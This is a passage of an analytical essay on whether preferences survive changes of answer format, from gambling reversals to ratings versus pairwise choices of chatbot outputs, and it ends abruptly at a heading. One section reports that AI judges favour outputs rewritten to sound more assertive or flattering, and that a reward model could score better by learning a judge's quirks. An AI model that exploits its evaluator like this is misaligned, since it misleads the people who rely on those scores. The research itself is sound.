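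Comparisons between separate meta-analyses mix different tests and samples. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) compared the two formats within one meta-analysis. It found that faking still occurs with forced choice but is generally smaller, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026).

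The protection against faking depends on giving people equally attractive options. If one statement is about being careful and the other about losing one's temper, an applicant can easily see which to pick. But mixing favourable and unfavourable statements is also the best way to recover a person's absolute level, as Schulte and colleagues point out, so blocks that reveal more about level are usually easier to fake.

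Even without faking, the options in a block can differ widely in appeal. In the German questionnaire's positive blocks, statements about Understanding had an average appeal of .90, while those about Preserving averaged −.67. The model allows for this through $\mu_i$, so a popular statement doesn't automatically raise everyone's score. But if nearly everyone picks the same statement, the choice reveals little about any of them. And because $\mu_i$ is the same for all respondents, it can't correct for differences in how much they care about making a good impression.

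A value's score also depends on which values it is compared with. Suppose Ana values achievement most and harmony almost as much. If the two always appear together, harmony usually loses, and simple scoring makes her look indifferent to it. The Thurstonian model corrects for the strength of the other option, but it assumes that an option has the same utility whatever appears beside it. Merk and colleagues warn that rewording one statement can change how the others in its block work. Chatbot outputs may well violate the assumption too. In the washing machine example, the long output looked like padding to Ana only when she saw it next to the short one.

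Adding a few ratings could restore some information about level. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* simulates questionnaires that combine rated statements with forced-choice pairs. However, the ratings would also reintroduce generous marking, so researchers would still need to model it.

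## Gambles that people choose one way and price another

Generous marking can't explain why Ana reversed the order of the two answers about the washing machine. Psychologists have studied such reversals most closely with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- the safe bet: a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar
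- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars

Both bets, the safe one and the long shot, are worth just under 4 dollars on average. In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers one bet to another should also ask more for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

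| Experiment | People | Chose safe bet, then priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, then priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary | 173 | 83% of safe choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| Buying prices, imaginary | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment, the students answered everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student, who picked the safe bet over the long shot all three times but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Casino patrons in Las Vegas later showed the same pattern in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, even with bets that lose money on average.

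The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected, among other things, that people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, so one group played a randomly drawn decision for real money. The incentive made little difference, since people chose the safe bet but priced the other one higher in 27% of all pairs without it and 25% with it. Economists often cite the experiment as evidence that incentives make reversals more common, because among people who had chosen the safe bet, the reversal rate was 56% without the incentive and 70% with it. That rate was higher in the paid group because fewer people there chose the safe bet.

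### Circular preferences or inconsistent questions

The student in the interview may have had circular preferences, which economists call intransitive. He could have preferred the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to 475 points, and 475 points to the safe bet, in which case his prices and his choice were both accurate. Alternatively, he may have violated procedure invariance, the rule that equivalent questions should produce the same ranking.

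Because one choice and two prices can't settle this, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. The test works when the sum lies between a person's two prices, as 475 points does here. If the student chooses 475 points over the long shot after pricing it at 550, his price was too high to be consistent with his own choices.

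| Long shot or the sum | Safe bet or the sum | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Sum | Intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| Sum | Sum | Long shot overpriced | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Sum | Safe bet | Both | 18.4% |

By this count, failures of procedure invariance explain 90% of reversals, mostly because people ask too high a price for the gamble less likely to win. The exact shares are less certain than they look, since one careless answer can move a reversal from one row to another.

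### Why people overprice the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, while the long shot needs a lot. In their first experiment, prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, and those for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below it.

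Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, gives more direct evidence that people use different information in the two formats. More people priced the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of .55), but the relative size of the prizes had no relation to which bet people chose (−.03). The possible losses correlated .82 with choices but had no such effect on prices. Psychologists later generalised the finding about prizes into the principle of scale compatibility, that people give an attribute more weight when they answer in the same units, as they do with prizes when they answer in dollars.

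As a second mechanism, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) argued in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* that people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when matching them, which means filling in a missing figure to make two options equally good. In one of their problems, one road safety programme would reduce yearly deaths to 500 for $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the programme that saved more lives. When others supplied a missing figure instead, only about 4% of their answers favoured that programme. Matching requires people to work out how much money a life is worth, which they can avoid when choosing by deciding that lives matter more than money.

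In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, judgments on a rating scale fell between choices and matching. People who rate chatbot outputs would therefore probably reverse their preferences less often between ratings and choices than gamblers do between prices and choices.

### Options seen together or apart

The gambling experiments changed both how people answered and how they saw the bets, since people chose between bets shown side by side but priced them one at a time. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish the evaluation scale (a choice, a price, a rating) from the evaluation mode (options seen together or separately), and show that changing the mode alone can reverse how people rank the options.

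In an experiment from Hsee (1996), *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to use a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. All the students answered on the same scale, the salary they would pay. Those who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Among those who saw only one candidate, the offers were $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with better grades. The gap among students who saw both could have been due to chance, but the shift between seeing both and seeing one was far too large for that.

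Hsee argues that this happens because some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could tell whether 70 programs was a lot. Seeing both candidates made experience easier to judge, so it had more influence. In further studies, Hsee made reversals appear or disappear by changing how easy the attributes were to judge.

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three later studies by Hsee, in which people who saw one option at a time valued the lesser one more. The team's conference abstract, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original studies. The evidence that people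 prefer the better option when they see both was weaker, although that had seemed the more obvious result.

Preferences between gambles also depend on whether people see them separately or together. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* found that people who saw gambles separately preferred the riskier ones, whether they were choosing or pricing, while those who saw them together preferred the safer ones. So some of the effect that psychologists attributed to naming a price may come from seeing the bets one at a time. Ana's two answers are ambiguous in the same way, because she rated the outputs separately but compared them side by side. A developer could find out whether the answer format or the separate viewing mattered by having raters score outputs they see together.

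### When the format changes the weights

These mechanisms are a problem for the simplest measurement model, which adds up trait, method effect and random error. For option $j$ in format $f$, a person's answer is

$$Y_{jf} = T_j + M_f + E_{jf}$$

where $T_j$ is how much the person values the option. The difference between the answers about two options is then

$$Y_{1f} - Y_{2f} = (T_1 - T_2) + (E_{1f} - E_{2f}).$$

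The method effect cancels out, so apart from random error every format gives the same order.

Now suppose the value is a weighted sum of the option's attributes $x_{ja}$, such as chance and prize, and that the format shifts each weight $w_a$ by an amount $d_{fa}$:

$$V_{jf} = \sum_a (w_a + d_{fa})\,x_{ja} = \sum_a w_a x_{ja} + \sum_a d_{fa} x_{ja}.$$

The last term is an interaction between trait and format. It depends on both the option and the format, so subtracting a constant for each format can't remove it. For example, the safe bet might score 9 out of 10 for its chance of winning and 3 for its prize, while the long shot scores 3 for its chance and 9 for its prize.

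| | Weight on chance | Weight on prize | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | .6 | .4 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Price | .4 | .6 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Average of the two | .5 | .5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Averaging the formats gives a tie, and including a second kind of price would put the long shot ahead. With enough pairs of bets, researchers could estimate the weights for each format. But they couldn't determine the format-free weights $w_a$, because adding any amount to $w_a$ and subtracting it from every $d_{fa}$ leaves all the answers unchanged, much as in the correlated-methods model. If the weights differ between formats and nobody has a reason to trust one format over the other, there is no single order of these two bets to recover.

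Many other pairs keep their order. With the weights in the table, the safe bet ranks higher in both formats if its lead in chance is more than 1.5 times the long shot's lead in prize, and the long shot ranks higher in both if its lead in prize is more than 1.5 times the safe bet's lead in chance. Only the pairs in between reverse. An option that is better on both attributes always ranks higher.

A multitrait-multimethod matrix can miss this kind of interaction altogether. If pricing shifts everyone's weights by the same amount, each person's preference for the safe bet drops by 2.4 points between the two formats. The preferences in the two formats then correlate perfectly across people, apart from random error, even though many people rank the bets in opposite orders in the two formats.

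### How much random error explains

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether their subjects were simply unreliable. They assumed that a share $p$ of true preferences favours the safe bet, and that people report the opposite of their true preference with probability $r$ when choosing and $s$ when pricing. The chance that someone chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher is then

$$p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s).$$

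They calculated $p(1-p)$ from the frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers. In the first experiment it came to .295, which is impossible because $p(1-p)$ can't exceed .25. They then tested the nearest possible case, $p = .5$, in which errors should produce equal numbers of reversals in both directions. But 42.5% of all answers were reversals towards the long shot and only 3.1% were towards the safe bet.

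But errors can produce lopsided reversals when $p$ is not .5 and one format is noisier. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the long shot, but 45% pick the safe bet when choosing and 12% price it higher. If the errors are independent, 39.6% of people will choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and 6.6% will do the opposite. That resembles the first experiment, but it requires the students' choices to have been almost random. The students didn't seem to feel that they were, since they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 out of 4 on average, and just as high for the preferences they later reversed.

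In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out how far choices and prices can differ if preferences are stable. Their basic requirement is that a person who picks the safe bet more than half the time also prices it higher more than half the time. The two percentages can otherwise differ, and people can vary in their preferences and in how noisy their answers are.

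They applied this to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 in which the same people had both chosen and priced gambles. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, as the usual account of reversals predicts. But even under the team's strictest assumptions, 80–90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

This supports stability less than it seems to, because group percentages are a poor way to detect instability. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. They assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, so a rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in about half of the groups, and less cautious in the other half. Choices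 tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure amount with a bet with two possible outcomes, but less cautious when the bet had three.

Other researchers give random error a smaller role. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of response mode and random choice, and *The Physics of Preference* (2023) cites work in which reversals were still hard to explain with standard theories of choice, even with random error added.

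### Is there a preference to recover?

Slovic has long argued that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of looking them up. On this view, choosing and pricing are different ways of working out an answer, and neither has to distort a preference that already existed. One student in the third gambling experiment said his assessment of a bet he saw alone had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". If many preferences are constructed this way, it is wrong to model them as a latent trait that causes the answers in every format.

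In interviews after that experiment, the experimenter told 11 students that their answers conflicted. Six changed one or more answers after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only after the experimenter showed how to make money from them. At the prices above, for instance, the experimenter could sell a student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would have lost 150 points and own neither bet. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who gave in may have corrected a mistake, or they may have constructed a new preference under pressure.

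Economists who believe in stable preferences often argue that reversals become less common with practice. In Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon*, people bid for gambles in repeated auctions with feedback. Reversals were common in the first round, but after five rounds the bids mostly agreed with the choices. Experience may have helped people discover what a gamble was worth to them, but they also saw market prices between rounds and could have moved their bids towards what others were willing to pay.

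Asking people to value bets differently may also remove the conflict. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that people have one set of preferences but find some comparisons difficult. To price a bet, people often go down a list of sure amounts and say whether they would take each. A long shot is hard to compare with sure money, so its price shifts towards the middle of the list, while an almost certain win is easy to price accurately. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, the usual reversals appeared when people valued bets in money. The reversals disappeared in the aggregate when people instead named the chance of winning that would make a bet as good as another prospect.

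The result also fits scale compatibility, since people who answer in probabilities should give more weight to probability. The simple additive model fails even if Shubatt and Yang are right, because the distortion depends on the format and is larger for some options than for others. But under their account there is still a stable preference to recover, and the account predicts which questions will distort it least.

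Repeating the questions can separate random error from the other explanations, since only random error averages out. If a person still chooses one bet most of the time but gives the other a higher average price, the format is probably shifting the weights or pulling prices towards the middle. Raters' judgments of chatbot outputs also vary between occasions, so a single reversal like Ana's doesn't show which explanation is right.

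## Chatbot outputs rated by some scales and compared in pairs

Ana is invented, but *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early attempt to count such conflicts in real chatbot feedback. Alpaca-7B, a small language model at the time, wrote five short outputs for each of about 5,200 prompts. People used two formats to judge 500 random pairs of outputs, each pair drawn from the same prompt. In one, they scored each output separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw both outputs and picked the better one or called them equal. This second format is a choice with a tie option, though the paper calls it ranking. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged a much larger set of outputs in both formats.

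To compare the formats, the researchers turned each pair of scores into a choice. The output with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. They concluded that ratings and choices disagree in about 60% of cases, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### What the 60% consists of

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
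| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the choices only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's ratings and choices matched in 40.6% of pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. In 14.2%, people rated one output higher but chose the other. These reversals made up about a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

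A tie in one format and a winner in the other don't necessarily contradict each other, because scores are coarse. The number of ties also depends on the procedure. For human ratings, the researchers averaged three raters' scores and apparently rounded the result to a whole number. An output with scores of 5, 5 and 6 would then get a 5, and so would one with scores of 4, 5 and 5, although their averages differ by two-thirds of a point. When raters chose between outputs, the tie option included the words "Use Sparingly". Both details make it unsurprising that the ratings produced more ties (40.8%) than the choices (30.9%).

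However, the difference in tie rates explains only a small part of the disagreement. With these percentages, the two formats could still have matched in 90% of pairs. The actual match rate was much lower because ties often fell on different pairs in the two formats.

Some matches would occur even if the formats had nothing in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two sets of answers match only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always match. The ratings favoured the first output in 29.1% of pairs and the second in 30.0%, while the choices favoured them in 32.0% and 37.1%. Unrelated answers with these frequencies would match in

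$$.408 \times .309 + .291 \times .320 + .300 \times .371 = .330$$

of pairs, so

$$\kappa = \frac{.406 - .330}{1 - .330} \approx .11.$$

With 500 pairs, sampling error leaves a range of roughly .05 to .18. Among the pairs with a winner in both formats, kappa is about .32, so answers in the two formats agree somewhat more on which output is better than on whether the two differ. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the overall kappa is only about .06. Its raw agreement of 42% is slightly higher than people's, but it produced so many ties that more of them matched by chance.

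### How well people agree within one format

The kappa of .11 between formats is less damning because people did not agree closely even when they used the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others and report 62.7% agreement. Agreement between formats was only 40.6%, which suggests a large format effect, but the two percentages are scored differently. When only one side calls a tie, that counts as half a point in the 62.7% and as nothing in the 40.6%.

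Half a point for each of those cases raises the agreement between formats to

$$40.6 + \frac{45.0}{2} = 63.1\%,$$

which is slightly higher than the agreement within the choice format. Half credit is also very lenient. A rater who called every pair a tie would score about 65% against the majority choices, more than the real raters did.

Even with the same scoring, the figure within one format compares one person with a group of three, while the figure between formats compares two groups of three. Combining several people's answers removes some of the random error, so agreement should be higher between formats than within one if the format makes no difference. The two figures are about the same, which hints at a format effect. But rounding the ratings and randomly resolving three-way splits among the choices would also lower agreement between formats. Up to 22% of pairs can split three ways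 if the three raters judge independently.

### Different people in each format

The two formats also had different raters. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, describe the study as using the same annotators for both, but according to the study's appendix, 13 people gave the ratings and another 13 made the choices. A conflict between one person's ratings and another's choices can come from the change of format, the change of person or both.

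If the researchers assigned people to the formats at random, individual tastes would mostly act as random error. But with only 13 people in each group, one group could easily have had more people who cared strongly about accuracy, and that difference would look like an effect of the format.

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered in both formats, so a change of rater can't explain the conflicts between its ratings and its choices. But its instructions differed in more than the format. The researchers told it to think step by step before giving a score, but to print only its choice when comparing two outputs. They also gave it no tie option for the comparisons. Instead, they showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if it picked a different output the second time. This happened in 47.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. Much of the disagreement between its ratings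 and its choices may therefore reflect how unstable the choices were.

### Why the winner changed

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities in the two formats, especially when two outputs are about equally good. The outputs in reversed pairs were indeed closer, with scores that differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both formats had the same winner. But random error is also more likely to reverse close pairs. A single rater's score typically differed by 1.08 points from the average of three others, nearly as much as the average gap in reversed pairs.

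Raters' written explanations give more direct evidence. The team collected them for 50 pairs, again from different people in each format. One prompt asked what *Age of Empires* is and supplied a long passage about the video game series. The first output summarised the passage, and the second repeated it almost word for word until it reached the length limit. All three people who compared the outputs preferred the copy because it contained more detail. Those who scored the outputs separately gave the summary an average of 5 and the copy 4, and one complained that the copy "simply copies the input". Hsee's work on hiring decisions offers a possible explanation. The amount of detail is easy to judge when there is another output to compare, so it may count for more in a choice.

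That pattern may not be general. The paper's abstract describes the opposite, with people rating dense outputs higher but putting accuracy first when choosing. Across the larger set of human judgments, the preferred and rejected outputs both averaged 49.5 words. A few explanations can show how a reversal might happen, but the three scores for the copy included a 6 and a 2, so different raters might have produced no reversal.

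In a further test in the appendix, the team collected ratings from 1 to 7 for outputs shown side by side and compared them with ratings of outputs shown alone. The two sets of ratings gave different results (a winner or a tie) in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ratings and choices disagreed about as often, even though both sets in this test used the same scale. Seeing the outputs together may therefore matter as much as the answer format. But two rounds of separate ratings might have disagreed almost as often.

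Nobody can rule that out, because no person judged the same output twice in the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated their choices between chatbot outputs preferred the same one only 68% of the time. Bansal and colleagues checked their result by drawing a different three of the four raters for each item, and the rate of disagreement between formats hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. But a rate can stay the same while the individual answers vary a great deal.

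The study also measured only one trait, while Campbell and Fiske's matrix needs at least two. The instructions mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, but raters gave a single overall judgment, so the data can't show whether the two formats agree on any one of these qualities.

### Training and testing in the same format

In the second part of the study, the researchers tested whether the format used for training affects which chatbot looks better afterwards. They had too little human data for training, so they trained two reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, one by regression on 24,600 ratings and the other with the Bradley–Terry loss on a set of 46,500 comparisons. The second model's training had to leave out ties, so both models used about the same number of judgments.

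The researchers then used best-of-64 sampling. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 outputs for each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. This produced a rating-trained system and a choice-trained system without changing Alpaca itself. On 553 new prompts, people compared each system's outputs with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and pairwise choices. A win counted as one point and a tie as half a point.

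When people chose between outputs, plain Alpaca had a win rate of 33.9%, compared with 39.2% for the rating-trained system (a gain of 5.3 points) and 45.1% for the choice-trained system (a gain of 11.2). When people rated the outputs, the rating-trained system gained 5 points over plain Alpaca and the choice-trained system gained 4.3. Each system outperformed the other when people judged outputs in the format used for its training data.

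Shared method variance would produce this result. Suppose an output's score in format $f$ is $T + M_f$, where $T$ is its quality and $M_f$ is an effect of the format that differs between outputs, such as extra credit for detail in a side-by-side comparison. If the format effects are unrelated to quality and to each other, then

$$\text{cov}(T + M_f,\; T + M_g) = \begin{cases} V_T + V_M & \text{if } f = g\\ V_T & \text{if } f \neq g \end{cases}$$

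where $V_T$ is the variance in quality and $V_M$ the variance of the format effect, here the same in both formats. A system that selects outputs by their score in one format gets credit for both parts when tested in that format, but only for quality when tested in the other. For two equally accurate reward models, the gain of the mismatched one should be roughly $V_T/(V_T + V_M)$ of the gain of the matched one.

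In the human results, that ratio is .47 when people choose (5.3 to 11.2) and .86 when they rate (4.3 to 5). The simple model predicts equal ratios. It may be too simple, but the gains are certainly imprecise. If the 553 judgments per system are independent, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The choice-trained system's lead of 5.9 points under choices is about twice that, while its deficit of 0.7 under ratings could easily be chance. Evidence for a matching advantage depends on how much its lead changes between the two formats, which is 6.6 points with a standard error of about 4. The real error is probably somewhat smaller because both systems answered the same prompts, but the human data alone are only suggestive.

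They also do not rule out the simpler explanation that the choice-trained system was better and the ratings were too coarse to show it. Three repetitions with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge make this explanation less likely. The table shows the choice-trained system's lead over the rating-trained one, in percentage points.

| Judge and systems | Tested by choices | Tested by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People, original systems | +5.9 | −0.7 |
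| GPT-3.5-Turbo, smaller reward models | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, smaller reward models, ratings converted to choices for training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Alpaca retrained on the selected outputs | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The lead changes sign in every row. In the third row, both reward models used the Bradley–Terry loss, so the difference must come from the feedback. However, the second and third rows share a choice-trained system, so they are not independent, and the differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance.

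Another weakness of these repetitions is that GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training feedback and the test verdicts, with its own quirks in each format. A reward model could learn that GPT-3.5-Turbo favors a certain phrasing when it compares outputs, and then score better because the same judge evaluates it. That is also shared method variance, but we can learn little from it about human raters. In the human test, the feedback and the verdicts came from different judges, so a matching advantage would have to come from something that people and GPT-3.5-Turbo have in common when they choose. Such an advantage would be the more important finding, but the statistical support for it is weaker.

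### Stronger judges and easier pairs

When Bansal and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings and choices still disagreed in 50% of comparisons. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), however, GPT-4's scores and choices agreed in 70% of cases when ties counted, and in 97% when both produced a winner. Much of the gap is probably because the second study used outputs from six models of very different ability, while all of Bansal and colleagues' pairs came from Alpaca-7B. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues more generally that the inconsistency of AI judges depends on how close the two outputs are.

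Later models show the same kind of conflict at lower rates. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared scores on a five-point scale with pairwise choices for outputs from a variety of models. They found conflicts, including ties in only one format, in 28% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 23% with Llama-3.1-70B. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 24%, far below the 58% in the earlier study, which again suggests that which pairs are selected matters at least as much as how strong the judge is. Part of the conflict came from the coarse scale. GPT-4o's rate fell to 23% when the scale was changed to 100 points and the judge's likely scores were averaged.

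Other conflicts look more like method effects. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs that four AI judges had already decided and rewrote the losing output to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten output in about 35% of cases when they compared the two, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. The scores may have been stable partly because the judges often gave similar outputs the same score. In another test, with outputs that followed their instructions equally well, the same judges gave identical scores in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

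If an assertive tone helps a response more in choices than in ratings, a system trained on choices can learn to sound assertive and will look better in a test based on choices. This could plausibly explain the matching advantage, but Tripathi and colleagues studied judges and did not train systems on the two kinds of feedback. *Before the Action* (2026) also found that the ranking of much newer models depends on the test format, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between .52 and .82 across subject areas. It did not vary how the models were trained. The *TrustJudge* team trained models on preferences derived from five-point and 100-point scores, but tested them only by comparison. To replicate the matching advantage with stronger models, researchers would have to train models on each kind of feedback and test every model in both formats.

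## The same people rating the same chatbot outputs again

Bansal and colleagues did not collect repeated answers in one format, so an unknown share of the conflicts they counted is ordinary inconsistency. Suppose, for example, that Ana has a favourite in every pair of outputs and picks it 80% of the time. If she judges each pair twice, she will make the same choice in .8² + .2², or 68%, of cases, which happens to be the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Her answers in two equally noisy and otherwise identical formats would then conflict in the remaining 32%. That is close to the share of reversals in Bansal and colleagues' data, although the match is partly luck, since they combined the answers of three people. A conflict rate of this size is evidence of a format effect only if people contradict themselves less often within each format.

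*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, has the same gap. In it, 530 people talked to four chatbots side by side, then ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The chatbot with the highest rating also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. The researchers call this self-consistency and use it as a ceiling for AI programs that simulate the participants. But people gave only one ranking and one set of ratings per trial, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement in the other 31.2% comes from the format and how much from random error. If people who ranked the same four conversations again changed their first choice 31% of the time, there would be no sign of a format effect. If they changed it 5% of the time, the format would explain most of the disagreement.

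### Accidental repeats in PRISM

The 530 people had earlier contributed to the dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). That project recruited 1,500 people to chat with 21 language models about subjects they chose. Participants saw up to four outputs to their first prompt and two at each later turn. They scored every output on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The project had no planned repeats, but some people got the same output to the same prompt more than once.

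Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 136 pairs of judgments in which one person had scored similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, the output and the language model were identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought explained the difference.

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
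|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | An output that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

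A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that people's answers to the same political question on different occasions were often only weakly related, apparently because many of them had no view and answered anyway.

We can't tell from the 44 cases how reliable the ratings are, because Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. They do not report how many identical outputs got similar scores. Forty-four inconsistent cases would be alarming out of 50, but not out of 600.

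Their broader figure, that 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, doesn't fill this gap. In 70 of the 136, only the prompts matched, and people can reasonably give different outputs different scores. An appendix reports a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, but for a pool of 43,933 pairs, which probably includes many different outputs to a single prompt because the search matched prompts.

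The 15-point cutoff is also too low to rule out noise. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of a person's score differences. If those differences are normally distributed around zero, 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation whatever the cause.

People rating identical outputs may also have faced different tasks. Participants saw each output next to others, so the same greeting could have been the best of one set and the worst of another. The researchers also did not require the earlier conversation to match. One of their constructed preferences involves a reply that agrees to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, and the quality of that reply depends on what came before it. After the first turn, people scored two outputs from the same model together, so some of the identical outputs may have appeared on the screen together.

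The split between non-attitudes and constructed preferences rests mainly on content. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of eight factual answers, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They present this pattern as support for their categories, although content was one of their sorting criteria. The scores barely separate the two groups, with average differences of 36.5 and 33.1 points. The researchers acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently, and that an absent opinion and a very unstable one can produce the same behaviour.

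More repeats would help to distinguish a rater who expresses her opinions inconsistently from one who has no opinions. Suppose Ana scores ten outputs five times each. If she has opinions, her average scores for the ten outputs will settle at different values, but if she has none, they will all move towards the same value.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators in the United States rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the prompts themselves, not a chatbot's outputs, and nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. They considered three pairs of prompts equivalent, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons.

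| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large differences to wording and regard them as signs of constructed preferences. That is plausible for the reactor prompts, because random error would mostly have cancelled out over 91 people, so it can't easily explain a 15-point gap between the averages. But the prompts may also differ in substance. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some raters may have thought the second request was less dangerous.

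The app prompts had nearly equal averages, so the large differences must have gone in both directions. Either random error or raters reading the prompts differently would produce that pattern. Almost everyone found the Goldman Sachs prompts harmless, which left little room for disagreement. Without them, the 16.7% rises to 23%.

Random error alone could account for a figure of this size. If every rating had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 points, 16% of people who rated the same prompt twice would give ratings more than 30 points apart. The dataset has no exact repeats, so we don't know whether the real error is that large. Identifying a wording effect, like identifying a format effect, requires knowing how much ratings differ when people repeat exactly the same question.

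### Dropping inconsistent raters

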